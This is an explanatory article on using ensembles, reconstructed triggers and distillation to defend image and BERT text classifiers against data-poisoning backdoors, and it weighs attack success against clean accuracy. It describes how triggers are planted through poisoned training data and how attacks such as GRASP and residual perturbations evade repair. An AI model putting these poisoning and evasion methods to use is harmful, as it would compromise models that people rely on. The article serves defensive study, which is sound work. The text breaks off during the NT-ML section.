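# Combining several models to defend image classifiers against backdoors, and what it does to clean accuracy

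## Backdoors, ensembles and how both are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers (the weights) until the network's answers match the labels on a collection of example images. Someone who can interfere with training can leave a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that makes it return a label the attacker chose (the target class) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in the picture. The model works normally on other pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

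An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, called its members, into one prediction. Engineers mostly build ensembles to improve accuracy. Defenders against backdoors hope that a trigger that fools one member won't fool enough of the others to change the combined prediction. Whether this works depends on how the members acquired their backdoors. Combining models can also raise or lower accuracy on ordinary images.

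### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target class, picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on them and changes their labels to the target class. The share of the training set made up of these poisoned examples is the poisoning rate. The poisoned images have little in common except the trigger, so the network learns to connect the trigger with the target class.

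In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tested backdoors on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as one of the triggers. For every pair of digits, they trained a network to classify one as the other when the pixel was present. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images. They then used photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as a trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a Post-it note on it.

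*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned examples among 50,000 were enough. The attack's weakness is that the poisoned images are plainly mislabelled. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then ranked a poisoned training set by how badly each image fitted that classifier. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, and a person looking through them could see that the labels were wrong.

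A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Stamping the trigger on these images hardly works on its own. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network that can recognise a bird from its shape can classify the image without learning that a corner pattern also means "bird". Turner and colleagues therefore altered the images slightly before adding the trigger, making them hard for a network to classify but still recognisable to a person, so the network had to rely on the trigger. With 75 images altered this way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes.

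### What the defender has to start from

Defenders start with either a finished model or a training set, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds its benchmark of attacks and defences around these two cases. In the first case, the defender has a model that may contain a backdoor, and usually a small set of images known to be clean. A company is in this position when it downloads a model or pays someone else to train it. In the second, the defender has data that may contain poisoned examples and controls the training. This defender can give each member of an ensemble different data, which limits how many members any poisoned example reaches. A defender with a finished model has to make variants of it or find other models elsewhere. Nearly 60% of the 183 papers on backdoor defence that *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed start from a finished model.

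The usual way to repair a finished model is to train it further, generally on clean images, so that the backdoor fades, but this does not always work. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% when the trigger was present, whereas a network without a backdoor, retrained in the same way, lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was present. Surprisingly, Wu and colleagues found that retraining on clean images often removes a backdoor better when the poisoning rate is high. In one clean-label attack with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the retraining images correctly, so further training barely changed it. With 10% poisoned, the model classified only 92% correctly, so retraining had more errors to correct and changed the weights more.

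Another defence is knowledge distillation, in which a defender trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of one or more existing networks, the teachers. The student learns from the teachers' full set of scores for each image ("80% cat, 15% dog"), either alongside the label or in place of it. If the training images contain no trigger, the student is exposed only to the teachers' normal behaviour and has less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

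### Measuring an attack and a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Papers differ on which images they count. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class. This is the sounder practice, because otherwise a perfect model with no backdoor would show an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equally sized classes.

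An ASR means little without the clean accuracy beside it. A model that labels every picture "cat" has an ASR of zero against any attacker whose target class is something else. Yet researchers report ASR more often than clean accuracy. In the review by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of papers from AI conferences reported ASR and about 48% reported clean accuracy. For papers from security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%.

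The same team ran more than 3,000 experiments of its own, and some of the results come close to the broken model above. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a defence called AIBD brought the average ASR to 0.0% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, but average clean accuracy was only 3.5%. Clean accuracy was about the same (3.6%) with no poisoned data, so the defence itself had ruined the model. Another defence, BadExpert, kept clean accuracy at 81.0% but left the ASR at 66.8%. The team used each defence's default settings, which probably makes some of them look worse than they could be. It also repeated one experiment ten times and found that clean accuracy was stable for most defences but ASR varied widely for more than half of them, so a low ASR from a single run is weak evidence that a defence works.

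A single score that combines the two measures can still be misleading. Wu and colleagues use a "defense effectiveness rate", which subtracts the drop in clean accuracy from the drop in ASR, adds one and halves the result, counting any negative drop as zero. Applying no defence scores 0.5. A defence that takes a model from 100% ASR and 70% clean accuracy to 0% and 3.5% scores 0.67, although the model is then too inaccurate to use. They also use robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that still get their true label, which is more informative because it exposes defences that replace the attacker's label with another wrong one.

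All of these figures come from tests against particular attacks, and a different attack may do better. Certified accuracy is a stronger measure. It is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no tampering up to a stated amount, the certified radius, could have changed the answer. If a method has a certified accuracy of 60% at a radius of ten training examples, an attacker who alters ten or fewer examples cannot cause an error on that 60% of test images, whatever trigger they use. The other 40% may or may not be vulnerable. Some ensembles have such a proof because each poisoned example can affect only a limited number of votes.

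### The arithmetic of voting

The simplest way to combine models is a hard vote, in which each member names one label and the most common label wins. A soft vote averages the members' scores and picks the label with the highest average. Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the two on CIFAR-10. They trained four copies of one network, differing only in the randomness of training. Individually, the copies had accuracies between 93.5% and 94.0%. A hard vote reached 95.1% and a soft vote 95.4%.

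Soft votes use more information than hard votes, but they also give more weight to a member whose predictions are very confident. When Ju and colleagues added an overconfident and less accurate network to a different group, the soft vote's accuracy fell from 94.55% to 89.74%, while the hard vote's fell only from 94.33% to 94.13%. This matters for backdoors because a triggered network is often very confident. Suppose two clean members each give the true label a score of 0.55 and the target class 0.30, while a backdoored member gives the target class 0.99. The true label wins the hard vote two to one, but the target class wins the soft vote with an average score of 0.53.

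In a hard vote among seven members, all seven may have backdoors activated by the same trigger. If the trigger works on each member for 30% of images, independently of the others, and the member otherwise gives the true label, the attack succeeds when the trigger works on at least four members. There are 35 ways to choose exactly four, each with a probability of 0.3⁴ × 0.7³, for a total of 9.7%. Adding the cases of five, six or seven brings the ASR to 12.6%, less than half the 30% for a single model. If the trigger works on each member 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 99.7%, so the vote makes the attack more reliable than it is against a single model.

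| ASR of each member | ASR of a seven-member majority, if independent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 87.4% |
| 90% | 99.7% |

Voting therefore weakens a backdoor that succeeds less than 50% of the time against each member and strengthens one that succeeds more often. This calculation slightly underestimates the attack's success, because three votes for the target class can be enough to win if the members that ignore the trigger disagree about the true label. A weak backdoor can also become stronger after training. Turner and colleagues trained networks with a faint trigger and then tested them with a fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one succeeded essentially always. An attacker facing an ensemble whose members are each fooled 30% of the time may only need to make the trigger more visible.

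The same calculation explains why ensembles help on ordinary images. It is a version of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right if each juror is right more than half the time and they err independently. A majority vote of seven independent classifiers, each 94% accurate, would be right 99.96% of the time.

Real networks fall far short of that because their errors are correlated. Four networks with independent errors, each 93.5% accurate, would reach 97.7% in a hard vote even if every two-two tie counted as a mistake. Ju and colleagues got 95.1%, and their vote removed only about a fifth of the average member's errors. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under a mild condition called competence, voting never does worse than the average member, and the proportion of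 errors it removes cannot exceed the rate at which two members disagree divided by their average error rate. Networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly tend to disagree little, so they gain little from voting. Competence roughly requires that images misclassified by a minority of the members be at least as common as images misclassified by a majority. The condition held on the ordinary data the team checked. A strong backdoor breaks it on triggered images, because most members are then wrong together, so the guarantee does not apply.

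Correlation hurts the defence in the same way. If all seven members learned the same trigger from the same data and it succeeds against each of them on exactly the same 30% of images, it also succeeds against the majority vote on that 30%. Partial overlap is more likely in practice. Suppose the trigger succeeds against each member 90% of the time on a quarter of images and 10% of the time on the rest. Every member still has an ASR of 30%, but the majority vote's is 25.1%, about twice what independence would give. Each member's ASR is therefore not enough to predict the vote's. An experiment with seven real backdoored models provides a check on this calculation.

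### What an ensemble combines

The voting sum applies to ensembles that combine outputs, whether by a hard vote, a soft vote or, less directly, distilling several teachers into one student. Other defences combine different things. Some make several guesses at the attacker's trigger and use them together to retrain a single model. Others average the weights of several networks into one new network, so no vote takes place. A third kind treats disagreement between models as a sign that an image may carry a trigger. Such a system can refuse to classify the image, so its drawback is that it wrongly refuses some ordinary images, which clean accuracy may not record.

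## Repairing one model with an ensemble of reconstructed triggers

A defender who knew the attacker's trigger could repair a backdoored model fairly easily by stamping the trigger on clean images, keeping the correct labels and retraining the model until it stopped connecting the trigger with the target class. A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give almost every image the same label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) built a defence around one such pattern. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) found that a single pattern often gives a poor repair, and replaced it with an ensemble of networks that generate many patterns.

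### Reconstructing a single trigger

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger by searching for a colour pattern and a mask, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (replaced). The search minimises the model's error in assigning images stamped with the trigger to a chosen class, plus a penalty on the mask's total size. Wang and colleagues adjusted the penalty so that the trigger still sent more than 99% of images to the chosen class. They repeated the search for every class and flagged any class with an unusually small mask, because a backdoor lets a smaller change move images into the target class than into the others.

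They then retrained the model on a tenth of its original training data, with the reconstructed trigger stamped on a fifth of those images. On a network for German traffic signs, a single pass cut the ASR from 97.4% to 0.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. On a network that recognises 1,283 faces, the ASR fell from 97.2% to 6.7%, whereas retraining with the true trigger brought it to zero. Retraining on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% in all four models backdoored through poisoned data. The traffic-sign network's clean accuracy still fell to 92.0%, so the stamped images probably did not cause the loss.

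The reconstructed triggers differed from the originals. In the four poisoned models, they appeared in the right place with missing pixels or stray colours, but worked at least as well as the originals. In two face-recognition models with a different kind of backdoor, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were six to eleven times smaller than the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues suggested that a model may not learn its trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor does not need.

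To examine these differences, Qiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model with one 3×3 trigger, then reconstructed the trigger repeatedly from different random starting points. A colour trigger of that size has 27 values (nine pixels with three colour values each), so every possible trigger is a point in a 27-dimensional space. The reconstructed triggers formed a continuous region of that space, and many had a higher ASR than the original. They call this range of working triggers the "valid trigger distribution".

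The range can include patterns that look nothing like the attacker's. A model with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the same checkerboard with its colours inverted, and to some patterns in between. If the search finds the inverted version, retraining on it may leave the model's response to the original intact. A search from a different random start may find a better pattern, but the defender cannot tell which kind of pattern a search has found.

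### Generating the whole range

A generative model, a network that turns random noise into new examples, could produce triggers from the whole range. Such models usually learn from existing examples, but the defender has no example triggers and can only propose one and test it on the backdoored model. Testing every trigger is impractical, since even with two possible values for each of the 27 numbers there are 134 million of them. Qiao and colleagues therefore designed the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), which trains generators from these tests alone.

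The test function F(x) is the score the model assigns to the target class when trigger x covers part of a randomly chosen image. F replaces the ASR in training because the ASR counts whole images and so provides no useful gradient.

MESA trains one generator for each of several thresholds, written β. The generator for β = 0.8 should produce triggers for which F is above 0.8, spread evenly over all such triggers. Every trigger that passes 0.9 also passes 0.8, so the sets are nested, and adding them together gives a step function that approximates F. With ten evenly spaced thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, a trigger with F = 0.85 belongs to the eight sets from 0.1 to 0.8, which gives a height of 8/10, or 0.8. The error is less than one step if each generator covers its set evenly and is weighted in proportion to the set's size. The weights are necessary because a generator that covers a larger set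 produces each trigger in it less often.

Each generator learns by minimising this loss:

L = max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α × I

Here z is random noise, G(z) is the trigger that the generator makes from it, I is an estimate of how varied the triggers are, and α sets how much variety counts. The first term, called a hinge, penalises triggers that score below the threshold β. With β = 0.8, a trigger that scores 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, while triggers that score 0.85 or 0.99 add nothing. This term therefore doesn't reward the generator for concentrating on the strongest triggers. The second term lowers the loss when the triggers are more varied, as measured by entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly over the permitted set.

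Entropy is difficult to measure in many dimensions, so MESA instead estimates the mutual information between the noise and the trigger, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. If a generator makes the same trigger whatever the noise, the mutual information is zero. A second network, trained together with the generator, learns to distinguish real pairs of noise and trigger from mismatched pairs. How well it does this gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

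Qiao and colleagues set α to 0.1 and found that any value from 0.1 to 1 worked. At zero, the generator produced only a small cluster of triggers, and at 10 its triggers spread so widely that their average ASR was low. The team then compared thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Lower thresholds gave wider ranges, which mostly contained the ranges from higher thresholds, roughly as the theory requires.

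### From generators to a repaired classifier

The defender first finds the target class by running MESA once for each class and checking whether the generated triggers work. The defender then trains a generator at each threshold for that class, and retrains a separate copy of the backdoored model with each generator. During retraining, each image has a 1% chance of receiving a generated trigger, and all images keep their correct labels. The low rate is meant to preserve clean accuracy.

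The last step is to choose the threshold whose copy has the lowest ASR. A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure ASR, but a defender facing a real attack has no true trigger to test with. For that case, Qiao and colleagues retrain one model on a mix of triggers from all the generators.

The ensemble therefore consists of generators, and the final classifier is a single model. The generators are not used after retraining, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before. The repair can succeed even if only one generator produces triggers close enough to the attacker's, so the arithmetic of majority voting does not apply. Combining the retrained classifiers, for example by distillation, is a separate defence.

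### Results on 51 triggers

Qiao and colleagues started from a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A 3×3 grid of black and white pixels can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. They used each of the 51 as the trigger for a backdoor in a separate copy of the network, which they trained for ten more passes through the 50,000 training images at a poisoning rate of 1%. The trigger could appear anywhere in the image. The attack success rate averaged 98.7%. They used 8,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to find triggers and retrain the network, and the other 2,000 to test the repair.

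The search clearly identified the target class. Across all 51 triggers, generated triggers had an average attack success rate above 94.3% for the true target class and below 5.8% for the others.

Retraining with the generator for β = 0.9 reduced the ASR of the original triggers from 92.3–99.8% to 1.2–5.9%. The average after retraining was 3.4%, slightly worse than the 2.4% from retraining with the true trigger. With a single reconstructed trigger, the ASR after repair ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. On easier patterns, a single reconstructed trigger did about as well as MESA. On harder ones, the result varied greatly between repeated runs on the same model.

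Further tests used ten randomly coloured triggers on CIFAR-10 and another ten on CIFAR-100, where the target classes were chosen at random. The average ASR after repair was about 2%, so the method does not depend on black-and-white patterns.

The single-trigger baseline is a simplified imitation of Neural Cleanse. It optimises the pixels of a 3×3 patch directly, without a mask or size penalty, for five passes through the data, compared with 50 for the generators. This keeps the retraining procedure the same for both methods, but it doesn't show how the published Neural Cleanse would have performed. Qiao and colleagues ran the baseline ten times for each backdoored model, so they already had ten reconstructed triggers for each, but they don't report retraining once on all ten together. That would have been a more useful control, because it would have tested whether the generators add anything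 beyond having several different triggers.

The experiments also gave the defender the trigger's exact size and the attacker's rule for placing it. MESA requires at least the approximate size, and its generators can only make opaque patches of a fixed shape. Qiao and colleagues suggested having the generator also set each pixel's transparency, so that it could find smaller triggers within a larger patch, but left this for future work. Neural Cleanse doesn't need the size in advance, but on the 32×32 traffic-sign images it stopped detecting the backdoor reliably once the trigger grew beyond 14×14 pixels.

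These conditions are also easy by the field's standards, though common. In the review by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and most evaluations used simple visible patches. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a harder set of photographs.

### What the mixture of generators adds

The mixture did not consistently beat the best single generator. This would be expected if each generator has some chance of covering the original trigger, because adding others would then help little. The attack success rate after repair stayed below 9.1% for all 51 black-and-white triggers, both with the mixture and with the threshold β set to 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9.

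Mixing triggers from generators with different thresholds β means the defender doesn't have to choose a single value. The right β depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender doesn't know. If β is too high, the generated range may be too narrow to include the attacker's trigger, and if it is too low, the range is so wide that few of the generated triggers come near the attacker's. With 8,000 images, a 1% stamping rate and ten passes, retraining uses about 800 stamped images, so in an equal mix of three generators, each supplies the triggers for about 270. A badly chosen β then wastes some of the stamped images but leaves the rest useful.

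These tests are limited evidence that the mixture protects against a bad threshold, because none of the three they used was bad. A stronger test would include a threshold that fails when used alone and check whether the mixture still works.

The exact mixture is also unclear. In the main text, Qiao and colleagues describe equal weights and a fresh batch of triggers at every training step. In the appendix, they describe drawing four triggers from the generator for β = 0.9 and three from each of the others, ten in total over ten "rounds". The slightly unequal weights hardly matter, but the number of triggers could, because a repair that uses only ten would be very close to the missing control with ten separate reconstructions.

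### The cost in clean accuracy

Qiao and colleagues say they observed no loss of clean accuracy after retraining, but they give figures only for the original networks, 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on CIFAR-100. This is weak evidence. A test on 2,000 images has a margin of error of about one percentage point at 95% accuracy, so a small loss could easily go unnoticed. The retraining data may also have masked some damage, because its 8,000 images came from the CIFAR-10 test set and were new to the model. They amounted to 16% of the size of its training set, which is more than many defenders would have.

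Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) report the missing figures in *Neural Attention Distillation*, though for a less favorable setting. They ran the published MESA code on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the training set. They tested two attacks, one using an ordinary poisoned patch and the other the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. They compared MESA with retraining on the true trigger, ordinary retraining on clean images, and their own method, neural attention distillation (NAD). NAD retrains a copy of the backdoored model on clean images, then trains the original so that its inner layers respond to the same parts of an image as the copy's do.

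| Repair | ASR, ordinary patch | Clean accuracy | ASR, clean-label attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 85.7% | 99.2% | 82.4% |
| Clean images only | 17.2% | 81.2% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| MESA triggers | 5.0% | 81.2% | 31.2% | 79.1% |
| True trigger | 3.9% | 82.1% | 25.2% | 79.6% |
| NAD | 4.8% | 81.2% | 9.2% | 80.3% |

Against the ordinary patch, MESA again came close to the result with the true trigger, but clean accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Retraining on clean images alone lowered it by the same amount, so the small retraining set is the likely cause. MESA was less effective against the clean-label attack, leaving an ASR of 31.2%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with only 0.7 for retraining on clean images alone. Retraining with the true trigger still left an ASR of 25.2%, so most of the remaining ASR comes from the retraining step rather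 than from imperfect reconstruction.

Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they adjusted its main setting separately for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack could not do this, and mixing generators was meant to avoid that problem. Their results still show that MESA can reduce clean accuracy by several points when clean data is scarce.

### Later work on trigger reconstruction

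Researchers have continued to reconstruct triggers, though mostly to detect backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which teams competed to identify backdoored models. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach. In four image-classification rounds between June 2020 and February 2021, a team led from Purdue University scored 0.90 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means perfectly separating backdoored models from clean ones.

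TopoTrigger develops an idea close to MESA's. It searches for triggers several times, using one loss term that encourages the candidates to differ and another that favours compact shapes. A separate classifier then predicts from the candidates whether the model has a backdoor. Removing either term made detection worse, which supports the case for looking at several candidates. GangSweep, a 2020 method that *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes alongside MESA, also uses a generative network and targets models with several triggers.

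Other methods do not assume that the trigger is a patch. *UNICORN* (2023) needs a small set of clean images and tries every class as the possible target. It searches for a transformation of the image as well as a pattern, so it can represent triggers such as a colour filter. Reese and colleagues report an average ASR of 95.6% for its reconstructed triggers. This measure needs caution, because MESA's results show that a reconstructed trigger can work very well and still be a poor basis for repair. FeatureRE looks for the backdoor in the network's internal responses, and reduced the ASR to 0.26% in its own tests.

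The newer methods have weaknesses too. *BAN* (2024) identified a flaw in BTI-DBF, which tries to separate the internal features used for ordinary classification from those used by the backdoor. Its loss allows it to assign every feature to ordinary classification, leaving none to identify the backdoor. Some networks also have natural triggers, patterns that push images into another class even without a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe these as a substantial source of false alarms. Natural triggers could also narrow the wide gap that MESA found between the target class and the others, particularly if the defender has to search with a patch much larger than 3×3.

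Attackers have also found ways to evade trigger reconstruction. Gradual searches for a trigger work partly because a backdoored model's output changes slowly around triggered images, so an almost correct trigger still has some effect, which the search can build on. The GRASP attack alters this behaviour during training and evades such searches. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), Neural Cleanse and its extensions also have great difficulty with triggers made of several parts. Attackers can also plant several separate triggers for one target class. When Wang and colleagues planted nine in one traffic-sign model, a single run of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one, although three rounds of detection and retraining brought the success rates of all nine below 5%.

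Removing a backdoor remains harder than detecting one, and Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repaired model still responds to other triggers. For each image, they computed a faint perturbation that changed each colour value by at most an eighth of its range and was designed to produce an internal response like the original trigger's. On CIFAR-10 models repaired with NAD, the original trigger's ASR had fallen to 7% to 10%, but the perturbations succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. They often still worked after retraining with the true trigger. Retraining on correctly labelled perturbed images mostly failed to remove the backdoor.

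These perturbations differ from MESA's triggers, which are single patches that work on many images. Some of their success may also be unrelated to the backdoor, because perturbations computed for one image can fool clean networks too. Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the evidence for MESA. Qiao and colleagues showed that a backdoored model responds to many triggers, some stronger than the attacker's, but they measured only the original trigger's ASR after the repair. An attacker with a copy of the repaired model could run MESA on it again and look for a patch that still works.

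## Distilling several retrained copies into one model

Different retraining methods remove different backdoors, and a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot tell which method has worked. To avoid having to choose, a defender using ensemble distillation retrains several copies of the backdoored model on clean data, each by a different method, and then trains a student to imitate them all, which produces a single model, as MESA does. If the copies make the same predictions on ordinary inputs but keep different traces of the backdoor, the student should mostly learn the behavior they share.

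### Three teachers for one student

Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *BDEKD*, developed this defence for text classifiers rather than image classifiers. They used clean data equal to 20% of the training set to make several teachers with most of the backdoor removed. They then enlarged the clean set with altered copies of its examples and distilled the teachers into one student. Against six attacks, the method lowered the ASR to about 17% and kept clean accuracy at around 85%.

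A 2024 method that appears to be an earlier version of this one uses three teachers. The defender makes the first by ordinary retraining, the second by resetting part of the network before retraining it, and the third by fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean examples and retrains the rest. The student starts as another copy of the backdoored model and is trained to match the teachers' intermediate layers.

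The 2024 tests covered two sizes of BERT, a language model, on three classification tasks with six attacks. Across the 36 combinations, the average ASR fell from 94.7% to 15.4%, and average clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 79.3%. This ten-point loss of accuracy is large, and it also makes the ASR hard to interpret. One of the tasks, judging sentiment, has only two classes, so every mistake on an example from outside the target class counts as a successful attack. On that task the students misclassified 17.5% of clean examples and had an ASR of 15.6%. Much of the remaining ASR could therefore be ordinary error. The results also include no figures for any teacher alone, so it is unclear whether three teachers work better than one.

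*BDEL* (2025) has a similar name but is closer to bagging than to distilling retrained copies, because its members do not all start from one backdoored model. It trains members with different architectures on random subsets of the original, possibly poisoned, data, and needs no clean images.

### What one teacher can do

Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues compared with MESA, is close to the same procedure applied to images with a single retrained copy as the teacher. They tested NAD against six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

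| Model | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Retrained copy (in effect, the teacher) | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Student | 7.2% | 80.8% |

A student can therefore end up with much less of the backdoor than its only teacher. So even if a student with three teachers does better than each of them, the extra teachers may not have helped.

Li and colleagues suggest that retraining weakens the teacher's response to the trigger, and that training the student on clean images with that teacher's guidance weakens the response further. The teacher needs to be at least partly clean, since the ASR fell only slightly when they used the untreated backdoored model to teach a retrained student.

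Another experiment used teachers that had never seen a poisoned example, because they were trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data. Against an ordinary patch trigger, five such teachers with different architectures produced students with an ASR of 3.0% to 4.7%. However, these teachers were only 61% to 65% accurate, and their students' clean accuracy was 74.5% to 79.1%, compared with 81.2% for a student taught by a retrained copy. A weak teacher can therefore remove a backdoor but lower the student's clean accuracy, and the same could happen in an ensemble if one of the retraining methods badly damages its copy.

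Other experiments suggest that distillation works mainly because of the clean images. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) removed backdoors by training a student on a single suspicious model's outputs for clean images, without retraining the teacher first. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) examined methods that generate artificial images for the student instead of using real ones, and found that backdoors can pass from teacher to student. It covered ten types of backdoor and four distillation methods.

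Distilling one teacher does not always work as well as it did for Li and colleagues. *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder* (2024) applied the method to image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other classifiers to use. The attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 27.5%, and accuracy fell by 6.35%. Another version of the paper, *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024), compared four ways of making the single teacher, including fine-pruning. Ordinary retraining worked best, so a more elaborate teacher does not necessarily help.

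A defender can also combine retrained copies into one teacher before distilling into a student. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) repairs a model in rounds and averages the students from several earlier rounds to make a better teacher. Its predecessor used a single repaired model as the teacher in each round. All the models in the average come from the same backdoored network.

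### Why retrained copies can keep the same remnant

All the copies start with the same weights, including those that carry the backdoor. Clean images barely activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so training on them barely changes those neurons. If the model already classifies nearly all the clean images correctly, as in the clean-label example from Wu and colleagues, retraining hardly changes any of its weights. The copies are also usually retrained on the same small clean set. Different random seeds or image alterations may make their weights differ slightly, but any part of the backdoor that retraining leaves unchanged in every copy will still be shared by all of them.

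A low ASR does not rule out such a remnant, since the perturbations still fooled models repaired with NAD. An attacker may be able to compute such perturbations without the repaired model's weights, by submitting images and observing the outputs. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) introduced this attack, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took it up. According to the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), it is also unclear how well NAD works if retraining fails to remove the teacher's backdoor.

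Part of the backdoor can survive distillation even though the student never sees a triggered image. The student starts with the backdoor and keeps whatever part of it distillation doesn't change. Imitating the teachers' inner layers also moves the student towards any response to the trigger that remains in those layers. Li and colleagues found that a student trained for 20 passes through the clean data overfitted to its partly cleaned teacher, and they recommended stopping after about five. Training with several teachers moves the student towards roughly their average. Averaging partly cancels the differences between the teachers but leaves any remnant of the backdoor they all share at full strength.

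Using several teachers would not help much if each were as weak as the retrained copies in Li and colleagues' experiment, even if they failed independently. If three such copies took a majority vote, failed independently and otherwise gave the true label, the average ASR over the six attacks would be 35.2%, compared with 37.4% for one copy. The vote would lower the ASR of attacks that succeed less than half the time against one copy, but raise that of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack from 75.1% to 84.5%. Majority voting therefore cannot explain an ASR as low as NAD's 7.2%.

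Different retraining methods may give more useful variety than repeated runs of one method. In the same tests, ordinary retraining worked much better against a patch trigger than against the clean-label attack. Fine-pruning worked better against the clean-label attack, leaving an ASR of 29.9%, compared with 99.7% for the patch. Choosing the better of the two methods for each attack would give an average ASR of 24.7%, which supports BDEKD's use of different methods. However, the defender cannot make that choice without the trigger, and a teacher that keeps almost the whole backdoor could make the student worse.

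There is another reason some backdoors would survive in every copy. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the teacher's training and chooses a trigger that already occurs naturally in clean images. Unlike an artificial patch, such a trigger appears during distillation, so the teacher can pass the backdoor to the student. Several copies of that teacher could all pass on the same backdoor. A defender could avoid teachers with a common origin by buying them from separate suppliers, as Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025) propose in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*.

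### NT-ML: two models that teach each other

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) creates two models that differ before either is trained on clean images. The defender needs the poisoned training set, control over training and a small clean set, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use the method.

It starts from the observation that when a backdoored network classifies a dog image containing the trigger as a truck, "dog" often still has the second-highest score. For one CIFAR-10 model with a patch trigger, the true label was among the top two classes for more than 80% of triggered images. The network's full set of scores therefore contains information about the true class that the poisoned label lacks.

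The defender first trains a standard model on the poisoned data in the ordinary way. A second model, which appears to start as a copy of the first, then trains on the same images with the standard model's scores in place of the labels. For each image, this step ignores the score of the class named on the training label and rescales the rest to add up to one. The loss is:

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the standard model's rescaled score for class i, qᵢ is the second model's, and the sum covers every class except the labeled one. Suppose a poisoned image of a dog is labeled "truck", and the standard model gives truck 0.90, dog 0.06, cat 0.02 and the other classes 0.02 in total. Without truck, the rescaled scores are 0.6 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.2 for the others, so the second model learns that the image looks most like a dog. Huo and Wolter call this non-target training.

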